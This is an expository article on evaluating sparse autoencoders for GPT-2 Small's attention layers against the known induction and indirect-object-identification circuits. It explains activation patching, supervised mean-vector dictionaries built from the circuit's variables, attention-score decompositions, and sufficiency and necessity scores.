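# Testing sparse dictionaries of attention layers against known transformer circuits

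## The question and the two known circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the internal activations of a larger network. An activation is the vector of numbers that some part of the larger network produces at one point in a text. The SAE approximates it as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, called a dictionary. A feature is one of these vectors together with the amount of it present in a given case. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained network carries out, adopted SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, each as its own direction, with only a few present at a time. If activations are sparse sums of this kind, an SAE might find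 the features that the network uses.

An SAE might also learn features that differ from the model's true ones. The training objective measures only how closely the SAE rebuilds the activation and how few features it needs, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare the result with. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states formally that the reconstruction can match the activation even when the learned features do not match the true ones.

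In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial data whose true features were known. They made each activation by summing about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, and the best recovered 43%. On real language models, they froze parts of the SAE at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing. So interpretable features are also weak evidence that an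 SAE has found the features a model uses.

Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction can even mean rejecting the correct one. In a toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE built by hand from the correct features reconstructs worse than a trained one whenever both may use fewer features than the data contain. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on a tenth of the usual data reconstruct nearly as well as SAEs trained on all of it. Yet in one of their set-ups, only 29% of the features had a strict one-to-one counterpart in the full-data SAE. Two dictionaries can evidently reconstruct about equally well with largely different features, so they cannot both match the features the model itself uses.

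One remedy is to test dictionaries on a behaviour whose mechanism is already known. A circuit is a set of model components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers established the circuits in question without SAEs, by intervening on whole components and measuring the output. Their results show which information must be present at which places in the model, so a dictionary for one of those places can be tested on whether it captures that information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a set of tests on this idea. They preferred it to checking features against concepts such as sentiment because the model may not compute with the concepts that people find meaningful. The circuit is itself a hypothesis supported by evidence, so when it disagrees with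 the dictionary, either may be wrong.

Most of these tests use GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by present standards. Researchers still use it because they understand its internals unusually well. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, is a sparse-feature study of the same model on the same task.

### What an attention head computes

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. MLP layers work on each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. After the final layer, a matrix turns the vector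 at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel; GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_j$ at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. To find out how much position $i$ should take from position $j$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. A softmax then turns these products, over all positions up to $i$, into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The weights are the attention pattern, and a head "attends to" a position that gets a large weight. The head then forms

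$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

and adds $W_O z_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$, where $W_O$ is the head's slice of the layer's output matrix. The vector $z$ is the attention head output that the dictionaries below have to rebuild.

Queries and keys determine where information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what information moves. Elhage and colleagues point out that these are separate operations. Each head's result stays in the residual stream, so a later head can use it to compute its queries, keys or values. An early head can therefore change where a later head attends without contributing to what the later head copies.

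### What the autoencoder does with it

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how much of each feature is present, and a decoder, which adds the features up. In the standard form that Makelov and colleagues use, for an activation $a$,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat a = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b_{dec}.$$

The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so that most entries of $f$ can be exactly zero. The vectors $d_j$, the columns of the decoder matrix, are the dictionary, and the two $b$ terms are constants that the SAE learns. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total amount of activation,

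$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ buys fewer active features at the price of a worse reconstruction. The $d_j$ have length one; otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active, so that the penalty does not also shrink the strengths. A top-K SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations in each case, setting the others to zero.

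Makelov and colleagues compute dictionaries for single attention components, such as the output of one head. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead join the $z$ vectors of all the heads in a layer end to end and train one SAE on the result, so as not to miss features that several heads write jointly. Each dictionary vector then divides into one slice per head, and the relative length of a slice gives a rough estimate of how much that head contributes to the feature. On GPT-2 Small, their SAEs used between 3 and 21 features at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing the real $z$ with the reconstruction preserved 76 to 99% of the predictive performance that the model loses when the layer's $z$ is replaced with zeros. They judged 30 features per layer by eye and found about 80% interpretable. Korznikov and colleagues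 give reason to distrust good scores of this kind, so it remains unclear which variables the features stand for.

### How researchers find out what a component does

The first circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Success is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which established the circuit, reports a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over 100,000 prompts, making the right name roughly 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The model gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because it counts a prompt as solved only when the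 right name beats every other token, not just the other name. The logit difference changes even when an intervention reduces the right name's lead without reversing it, so it can detect components that make small but consistent contributions to the task.

Activation patching runs a model on one prompt, replaces an activation with the one from the same place in a run on another prompt, and records how the output changes. If the prompts differ only in which name is repeated and the patch changes the prediction, the activation carries information about the repeated name that later parts of the model use.

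Wang and colleagues also devised path patching to separate a head's direct effect on a target from its effects through other heads. They run the model on an ordinary prompt and on one with three unrelated names. They then repeat the ordinary run with one head's output taken from the three-name run and all other heads frozen at their ordinary values, and record the input the target would receive. In a final run, they give the target that input and let everything after it respond normally. The target may be the final logits, or only the queries, keys or values of a chosen group of heads.

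Ablation removes information instead of swapping it. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, a value the later layers may never otherwise receive, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. This erases information that varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant, so the choice of dataset determines what the ablation removes. In every IOI prompt one name occurs twice, so averaging over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names to remove that too.

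### Induction

The simpler of the two circuits, the induction circuit, copies patterns from earlier in the text. In a passage about the Dursleys of *Harry Potter*, the name is split into several tokens, including "urs" followed by "leys". When "urs" appears again, a transformer with a working induction circuit gives "leys" a high logit because it followed "urs" before. The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved.

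Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. It takes two heads:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer, working at the position of the first "leys", attends one position back and copies a trace of "urs" into the residual stream there.
2. An induction head in the second layer, working at the new "urs", forms a query that matches traces of "urs". The key at the first "leys" contains such a trace, so the head attends to "leys", copies it, and raises its logit.

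The keys are therefore shifted by one token, so the induction head attends to the token that came next instead of the repeated token itself. A model with a single attention layer cannot do this in the same way, because the keys must contain an earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues call this mechanism the minimal version. Other models match on more than one preceding token, and models with suitable position information can get the same result in a different way.

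As part of their evidence, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly the weights of each second-layer head read what each first-layer head writes. In this model they found a substantial connection only through the keys, from a single first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token. A software bug affected their first diagram of these measurements, which they later corrected, so their other tests deserve more weight. In one, they ran the model on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the token that was about to recur. They also tested the two-head account's requirement for one matrix that matches a token with itself and another that raises the logit of the token attended to. Both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for all the induction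 heads. The selection of heads could not have guaranteed this, since a strong connection between two heads can have either sign. Elhage and colleagues grant that eigenvalues are an imperfect summary of copying.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to larger models, where tracing the weights is much harder. It therefore defines an induction head by two properties measurable on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying). This definition doesn't require knowing where the head's keys come from.

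Olsson and colleagues make the larger claim that such heads produce most in-context learning, which they define as predicting late tokens in a text better than early ones. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appears in a short window early in training, when induction heads also form. This timing is weak evidence that the heads cause the ability, so they changed the architecture to let each key mix in the key of the previous token. One-layer models, which otherwise lack the ability, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. They call the ablation evidence for small models with MLP layers suggestive, and they had only correlations for their largest models.

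*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of zero-ablating the induction heads in newer models on a synthetic sequence task. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion stayed somewhat above it. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little harm. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the weights behind an induction head have a simple structure in a minimal setting, and showed that movement along three dimensions of the parameter space accounts for the head's appearance during training.

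GPT-2 Small also has induction heads. Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer 5, head 5 and layer 6, head 9, counting from zero) were among the five with the strongest prefix matching, and they also copied tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. All four heads also belong to the IOI circuit, where the induction heads have a rather different role.

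### Indirect object identification

Three variables describe an IOI prompt. IO is the name to be predicted (Mary), S is the repeated name (John), and Pos is which of the two comes first. A few positions also have labels. S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", S1+1 is the token after S1, and END is the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. An obvious way to do the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues' circuit does approximately this with 26 heads in seven classes.

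| Class | Heads | Attends from, to | What its output carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, (0.10) | S2 to S1 | Pos |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 to S1 | S, for use in the induction heads' keys |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, (5.8, 5.9) | S2 to S1+1 | Pos |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END to S2 | S and Pos |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END to IO | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END to IO | IO, with the sign reversed |
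| Backup name mover | 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; also 9.0 and 9.7, and 11.2 and 11.9 | END to various names | a name, mainly once the name movers are gone |

(Heads in brackets have blurred attention patterns and a weaker claim to their class.)

On the example prompt, the duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John", where the previous-token heads have written information about "John". Both the duplicate-token and induction heads write information about the position of the first "John". At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and collect that information along with the name itself. Their output enters the queries of the name movers and lowers the match with "John". The name movers therefore attend to "Mary" and, since they copy whatever they attend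 to, copy that name.

Wang and colleagues traced this circuit backward from the output. Path patching each head's direct route to the logits identified a handful of heads in the last layers. Three of these raised the logit difference, and their attention to the IO name averaged 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed early representations of names through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five output tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

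Next came the question of what steers the name movers towards "Mary". Path patching into their queries picked out the four S-inhibition heads, and patching all four together moved attention back to the first "John". These heads could be passing on the name to avoid, or the place to avoid, or both. Wang and colleagues separated the possibilities by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the two names in the first clause, for instance, reverses the position but keeps the repeated name the same. The unaltered logit difference on this dataset was 3.55. With only the position reversed it fell to −0.99, so that the model now leaned towards "John". With the position intact and an unrelated name it was still 2.45, and with both reversed it was −3.16. The sum

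$$2.31\, s_{pos} + 0.99\, s_{tok}$$

fits the results with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Here $s_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{tok}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the opposite one. Both S and Pos pass at this step, then, and Pos counts for more than twice as much. What exactly the position signal encodes, Wang and colleagues left open.

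Wang and colleagues traced the signal one step further back, to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads with a reversed position produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching them with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8%. These heads therefore pass on the position (Pos) but very little about the repeated name (S). The name presumably reaches the S-inhibition heads directly from the second "John", which they already attend to. The IOI circuit also differs from ordinary induction here, because nothing copies "went" to the output. Later heads instead use the induction heads' result as a pointer, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

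An experiment that altered the prompts supports this general account. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of prompts on which the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

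This work is useful for testing dictionaries because it maps where each variable should appear in the circuit. IO should be in the output of the name movers, S and Pos in the output of the S-inhibition heads, and Pos in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing one head alone has a small effect, so Makelov and colleagues intervene together on groups of heads that share a role, which they call cross-sections. Many places in the circuit hold both S and Pos, and the queries of name mover 10.0 hold all three variables. This overlap makes the test worth running because it gives a dictionary variables to disentangle.

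Two classes of heads complicate this account. Negative name movers attend like name movers but lower the logit of the name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions, avoiding large losses when they are wrong. The group found the backup name movers by ablating all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Only four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers in the intact model. Why they compensate is unclear, though Wang and colleagues guess that the cause is dropout, the practice of switching off random parts of a network during training. Because other heads can compensate, a small effect from removing a component, or from removing the features that a dictionary finds in it, does not prove that the intact model does not use it.

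When every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated, the circuit's 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference, though Wang and colleagues' harder tests cast doubt on whether the list of heads is complete. The circuit includes only attention heads. The MLP layers run as usual throughout, and ablating the first one alone reverses the sign of the logit difference.

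## Building a reference dictionary from the circuit's known variables

Wang and colleagues worked out which of the variables IO, S and Pos each group of heads carries. An SAE cannot be compared directly with a list of variables, because the list contains no vectors. Makelov and colleagues therefore compute a dictionary from prompts whose variables they know, with one vector for each value of each variable, such as IO being Mary. Like an SAE, this supervised dictionary rebuilds an activation as a constant plus a sum of a few vectors, so researchers can run the same tests on both.

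### One vector for each value

Take a single activation in the circuit, such as the output of name mover 9.9 at the final "to", and write $a(p)$ for its value on prompt $p$. If the prompt has IO name $x$, repeated name $y$ and position $w$, the dictionary approximates the activation as

$$a(p) \approx \bar a + u_{IO=x} + u_{S=y} + u_{Pos=w},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation over all IOI prompts. For the prompt about Mary and John, the three vectors are those for IO being Mary, S being John, and IO coming first. Each vector is a conditional mean minus the overall mean:

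$$u_{IO=x} = \mathbb{E}[a(p) \mid IO(p)=x] - \mathbb{E}[a(p)],$$

and likewise for S and Pos. The prompts in which Mary is the IO name differ in their repeated names and positions. Averaging over them therefore cancels what S and Pos contribute and keeps what "Mary" contributes.

In an SAE, the decoder bias corresponds to $\bar a$. An SAE also computes a strength for each feature on each input, whereas a supervised vector is either added at one fixed strength or left out. Makelov and colleagues defend this restriction by pointing out that a sentence either contains a name or doesn't, and either repeats it or doesn't. Fixed strength would be a poor assumption for a variable such as sentiment, which varies by degree.

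The formula also gives a simple way to edit an activation. To change the IO name from Mary to Anna, subtract one vector and add another:

$$a_{edited} = a(p) - u_{IO=Mary} + u_{IO=Anna}.$$

A small example shows how this works. Suppose that a head's activations have only two coordinates, and leave S aside.

| IO name | Position of IO | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | first | (3, 1) |
| Mary | second | (3, −1) |
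| Anna | first | (1, 1) |
| Anna | second | (1, −1) |

The overall mean is (2, 0). The two activations for Mary average (3, 0), so Mary's vector is (1, 0). Those for Anna average (1, 0), which makes her vector (−1, 0). In the same way, the vector for IO coming first is (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1), and the vector for IO coming second is (0, −1). Adding up the mean and the vectors for Mary and for first position gives (2, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1), the original activation. Changing Mary to Anna gives

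$$(3,1) - (1,0) + (-1,0) = (1,1),$$

which is what the head produces when Anna really does come first. The second coordinate, which encodes Pos, stays the same.

The edit starts from the real activation, not its reconstruction. If something else in the sentence had pushed the first activation to (3.2, 1.1), the same edit would give (1.2, 1.1), leaving that extra part unchanged.

For GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues computed the vectors from 20,000 prompts and validated them on another 5,000. They did this separately for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit, at the token positions where the circuit uses them. The prompts draw on 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, but only three sentence templates, so the names always fall at the same token positions. The results reportedly also hold when the positions shift. The mean logit difference on these prompts is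 about 3.3, slightly below Wang and colleagues' figure.

If all 216 names are equally common, the vector for each IO name is an average over only about 93 prompts, compared with 10,000 for each value of Pos, so the name vectors are much noisier estimates. Makelov and colleagues also describe a test set whose template and names do not occur in training. For the supervised dictionary, however, at least the names must occur in both sets, because the method gives no vector for a name that it has not averaged over.

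Each dictionary has more than 400 vectors, but a head's activations have only 64 dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. Even so, three vectors at a time are enough to approximate an activation. The superposition hypothesis describes this kind of arrangement, and Makelov and colleagues believed that nobody had found such a decomposition for a realistic language-model task before.

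### When the vectors vanish, and when to use least squares

It isn't always clear in advance which variables a head carries. The output of a name mover should carry IO, for instance, but perhaps not Pos. Including an irrelevant variable does little harm. If the activation doesn't depend on the variable, the average over prompts that share one of its values equals the overall mean, so the difference between the two is zero, or small when the number of prompts is finite.

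The vectors are also zero for some variables that the activation encodes. In the example above, call a prompt "matched" if it has Mary first or Anna second, and "crossed" otherwise. The activation is enough to tell which kind of prompt it came from. But the matched activations, (3, 1) and (1, −1), average (2, 0), and so do the crossed ones, so both vectors are zero. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier could not learn the distinction either.

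Makelov and colleagues use a theorem by Belrose and colleagues to show that these two things always go together. For any variable, the best linear classifier does no better than a constant guess exactly when all the conditional means equal the overall mean. To see why, start with a logistic classifier that gives every value $v$ its base rate $\pi_v$, whatever the activation. Let $1_v$ be 1 when the variable has the value $v$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to its weights for $v$ is

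$$\mathbb{E}[(\pi_v - 1_v)\, a] = -\pi_v\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid v] - \mathbb{E}[a]\big) = -\pi_v u_v.$$

The supervised vector $u_v$ is the direction in which changing those weights first reduces the loss. If every $u_v$ is zero, no change to the weights of any size reduces the loss, because the loss is convex.

Mean vectors are also convenient because each one depends only on its own variable and stays the same when a researcher adds others. But when two variables predict the same part of the activation, each variable's vector includes all of that part, so the reconstruction counts it twice. If the first letter of the IO name is added to the example, the letter M gets the vector (1, 0), just as Mary does, and the reconstruction of (3, 1) becomes (4, 1).

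Correlated variables cause a milder version of the problem. If Mary comes first in three quarters of her prompts and Anna in one quarter of hers, Mary's activations average (3, 0.5) and Anna's average (1, −0.5). Their vectors are then (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Changing Mary to Anna in (3, 1) gives (1, 0), which is halfway between Anna first and Anna second. The edit changes the position as well as the name because the name vectors include part of the position's effect.

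Least squares avoids this by choosing all the vectors together. It minimises the total squared error of the reconstructions,

$$\sum_k \big\| a(p_k) - \bar a - u_{IO(p_k)} - u_{S(p_k)} - u_{Pos(p_k)} \big\|^2,$$

where $u_{IO(p_k)}$ is the vector for whatever IO name prompt $p_k$ has, and similarly for the others. This is an ordinary linear regression. Let $A$ be the matrix whose rows are the activations minus their mean. Let $C$ have one column for each value of each variable, with a 1 wherever a prompt has that value and a 0 elsewhere. The solution is

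$$U = (C^\top C)^{+} C^\top A,$$

where the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse and the rows of $U$ are the vectors. At the solution, each vector is the average of what remains of the activations after subtracting the vectors of the other variables, so nothing counts twice. In the example with correlated names and positions, least squares recovers the original vectors, and the edit gives (1, 1) again. The objective is also close to that of an SAE, except that the labels decide beforehand which vectors are active.

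Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares when the variables are statistically dependent. They treat IO, S and Pos as independent in their IOI prompts, where the simple means worked best of the methods they tried. IO and S are slightly dependent, because the two names in a prompt have to differ. With 216 equally common names, Mary's IO vector therefore contains about half a percent of her S vector, with the sign reversed, which is much too little to matter.

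### Which variables to use

An IOI prompt can also be described with variables other than IO, S and Pos. The model might represent names and positions jointly, with one representation for "Mary as the IO name in first place" and another for "Mary as the IO name in second place", rather than representing position separately. To check this, Makelov and colleagues computed a coupled dictionary with two variables, one combining IO with Pos and the other combining S with Pos. This dictionary is more flexible than the independent version because the effect of position can differ from name to name.

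The coupled dictionary can always imitate the independent one by putting half of each position vector into each name vector:

$$u_{Mary,\,first} = u_{IO=Mary} + \tfrac12 u_{Pos=first}, \qquad u_{John,\,first} = u_{S=John} + \tfrac12 u_{Pos=first}.$$

The sum of the two is then the same as before. A least-squares fit could use the extra freedom for something else, but it mostly doesn't. Reconstructions from the independent version explain 91% to 100% of the variance in those from the coupled version, depending on the class of head and the type of activation. The figure is lowest for the outputs of the induction heads, so a little of their position signal may depend on the name.

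Makelov and colleagues also took the difference between a name's first-place and second-place vectors in the coupled dictionary, and measured its cosine similarity with the difference between the two Pos vectors in the independent dictionary. Identical directions would give 1, and two random vectors in 64 dimensions typically give about 1/8 in magnitude. The measured similarities were below 1 but significant at every place in the circuit that carries both the name and the position. This suggests that the model mostly adds position in much the same way for every name. The independent dictionary is also more convenient for editing, since changing Pos means exchanging one vector instead of two.

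A poor choice of variables can also make the dictionary worse. A prompt can naturally be described by its first, second and third names, such as Mary, John, John. These names determine IO, S and Pos completely, yet Makelov and colleagues found that a dictionary built on them approximates the model's behaviour poorly. The likely reason is the same as in the matched-and-crossed example. Pos depends on which two names are the same, and a sum of separate vectors for the three names cannot express that. Among prompts whose first name is Mary, she is the IO name about half the time and the repeated name the other half, so the vector for "first name is Mary" contains nothing about Pos. The same is true of the vectors for the second and third names. Least squares doesn't help, because by symmetry no single name in any place makes one position more likely than the other. The loss is serious because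 Pos is the larger part of the signal that the S-inhibition heads send.

This failure is useful evidence because, if any sensible-looking set of labels gave a good dictionary, we would learn little about the model from the success of IO, S and Pos. Makelov and colleagues also tried adding vectors for the gender usually associated with each name, and found no further benefit.

But good reconstruction is not enough to settle the choice. A dictionary with a separate vector for every combination of IO, S and Pos would need about 93,000 vectors, and could reconstruct any activation from just one of them at least as well as the independent version does. Changing Mary to Anna would then mean replacing the whole reconstruction, including the parts for John and for the position. Makelov and colleagues therefore also required that edits work and that the variables correspond to the internal states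 Wang and colleagues had identified.

### Splitting attention scores into products of features

A common test of a dictionary's interpretability compares when a feature is active with when its proposed meaning applies. Supervised features pass this test perfectly by construction, since the vector for Mary is active exactly when Mary is the IO name. Makelov and colleagues needed a test that their dictionary could fail, so they examined whether its vectors also explain why the heads attend where they do.

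An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key divided by 8, the square root of the head's dimension. The supervised dictionary splits the query into a mean and three vectors, and does the same for the key. The score is then approximately a sum of 16 products:

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{8} \approx \frac{(\bar q + q_{IO} + q_S + q_{Pos}) \cdot (\bar k + k_{IO} + k_S + k_{Pos})}{8}.$$

For the name movers, the query comes from the final "to" and the key from one of the two names in the first clause. The model computes these keys before it reaches the second mention of the repeated name, so they can only encode which name is there and whether it comes first or second. Since S and Pos in the query are supposed to steer these heads away from the repeated name, a dictionary that describes the mechanism well should give large products of S with S and of Pos with Pos, and most other products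 should be close to zero.

For head 10.0, this is largely what Makelov and colleagues found. Most products cluster tightly around zero. The S parts of the query and key interact at the first "John" and lower the score there, and the Pos parts interact at both names. There is also a third interaction, which the original account did not predict. The IO parts of the query and key have a negative product at "Mary", so the head also suppresses attention to the name it is supposed to copy.

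Head 10.0 therefore suppresses both names based on their identity, and in effect uses Pos to choose between them. The other two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, do not suppress the IO name in this way. The three heads belong to the same class in the circuit, but they evidently don't all find the IO name in the same way.

The query of head 10.0 contains the IO name, although the S-inhibition heads are supposed to send only S and Pos. To find the source, Makelov and colleagues split up the outputs of earlier heads at the final "to" and computed what each part adds to the query. The S-inhibition heads contribute S and Pos but no significant amount of IO. The IO part comes from heads 9.6 and 9.9, which copy "Mary" into the residual stream one layer before head 10.0 reads it. This adds a connection between name movers to the account of the circuit.

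The tracing step involves two approximations. The vectors only approximate the real activations, and the contributions are not strictly additive because a transformer rescales the residual stream before each attention layer. Makelov and colleagues used an average scale instead of the real one, which they report varies little between prompts. They also have some evidence beyond dot products, since removing either the IO or the S information from the queries of head 10.0 changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so later parts of the model do respond to it.

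The sparse pattern of products is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Other ways of computing the dictionary gave patterns that were less sparse and harder to interpret, and clean results are less surprising when the method was chosen because it gave the cleanest ones. This objection applies less to the suppression of the IO name, because nobody would have chosen a dictionary in order to find it.

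The finding might also partly explain why the backup name movers take over when the name movers are removed, which is an open question. The backup heads' queries also carry the IO name. If these heads suppress attention to a name that other heads have already copied, removing the name movers would lift the suppression. This is speculative, because the published decompositions of attention scores cover only the three name movers.

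### In what sense the dictionary is an upper reference

Makelov and colleagues call their supervised dictionary a "skyline" for SAEs, a standard for what an SAE could reasonably achieve. Without one, a low score could mean either that the SAE learned poor features or that no small edit at that place in the model changes one variable and leaves the rest alone. The supervised dictionary does well in most of the tests with only three active vectors, so a good sparse dictionary exists for those places. An SAE that does much worse there has not learned it or anything equally useful. Where the supervised dictionary also does badly, the result is weak evidence about the SAE.

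The standard is not a strict upper limit, though. An SAE can vary the strength of its features and may have thousands of them, so it could reconstruct activations better than a dictionary with fixed strengths. The mean vectors are also not optimised for editing, so a method trained directly on the success of edits, such as searching for subspaces by gradient descent, could in principle do better.

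An SAE also need not learn the same vectors as the supervised dictionary. Makelov and colleagues describe a hypothetical dictionary that represents each name by a large vector for its usual gender plus a small correction for the particular name. The correction could point in a very different direction from the supervised vector for "Mary", so a direct comparison would make the dictionary look wrong. Yet changing a name would take only two vector swaps instead of one. Their main tests therefore compare what two dictionaries can be used to do, whatever vectors each contains.

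The reference dictionary depends on people having chosen the right variables. Makelov and colleagues regard this as the central weakness of the approach, because fundamentally different sets of variables might fit the model's computation equally well. An SAE that found one of those other sets could score badly for reasons unrelated to its quality. They answer in part that people will want to control a model in terms of concepts they understand, such as which name comes next, so it is useful to know how well a dictionary supports that even if the model's own concepts are different. This seems a fair defence of the tests as a measure of usefulness, but a weaker one if they are meant to measure whether an SAE has found the model's true features.

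If Wang and colleagues had missed a variable, its information would remain in the difference between the real activation and its reconstruction. Researchers can check for this by giving the model only that difference and testing whether it can still do the task. A variable with the wrong interpretation is harder to detect. The Pos vectors contain everything that differs on average between prompts with the IO name first and prompts with it second. In sentences built from a few fixed templates, this includes the order of the names, exactly where the repeated name first appears, and how far that is from its repetition. Researchers can therefore use the dictionary to change the position signal successfully without learning which of these the model uses.

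The method also takes work for every new task, because someone has to identify the variables without relying on an SAE. Makelov and colleagues reduced this effort in two further case studies by editing only a few variables at a few places. In one, a small model trained on children's stories had to continue a sentence about a child who loves both an animal and a sport. The conditional means again gave vectors that could change either the animal or the sport without much effect on the other. They concede that these tasks are still artificial. No comparable way to build a reference exists yet for open-ended text, where nobody can list the relevant variables in advance.

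## Do the reconstructions carry the circuit's signal?

If a dictionary's reconstructions lack the information the circuit uses, the meaning of its features hardly matters. Makelov and colleagues therefore begin by running GPT-2 Small on the reconstructions and then on what they leave out.

### Sufficiency and necessity

For sufficiency, they take a group of heads, replace each activation $a$ with its reconstruction $\hat a$, and let the rest of the model run as usual. The score is the average logit difference after the replacement, divided by the clean average of about 3.3:

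$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{LD}(a \leftarrow \hat a)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{LD}_{clean}]}.$$

A score of 1 means that the reconstructions preserve the full average logit difference between the right and wrong names. A few prompts with very large logit differences could hide failures on the others, but Makelov and colleagues report that the values lie close to their mean.

For necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only the average activation plus the reconstruction error:

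$$a \leftarrow \bar a + (a - \hat a).$$

If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, the error contains nothing useful and the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone, which is mean ablation. The score measures how close it comes to that:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{LD}_{mean} - \mathrm{LD}_{error}|}{|\mathrm{LD}_{mean} - \mathrm{LD}_{clean}|},$$

where $\mathrm{LD}_{error}$ is the logit difference with the mean plus the error in place.

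Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.3, mean ablation lowers it to 0.3, and keeping only the error gives 0.9. The score is then $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$. A perfect reconstruction leaves no error and scores 1, while a dictionary that always returns the average leaves the whole signal in the error and scores 0.

If the logit difference responded linearly to the signal, the two scores would give nearly the same information. In the example, the error would hold 20% of the signal and the reconstruction 80%. Running the model on the reconstruction would give a logit difference of 0.3 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.7, a sufficiency of 0.82. But attention isn't linear, and a name mover might still attend to the right name with half the usual signal, so a reconstruction holding half of it would look sufficient. The half left in the error would also keep the model working, so the necessity score would be low.

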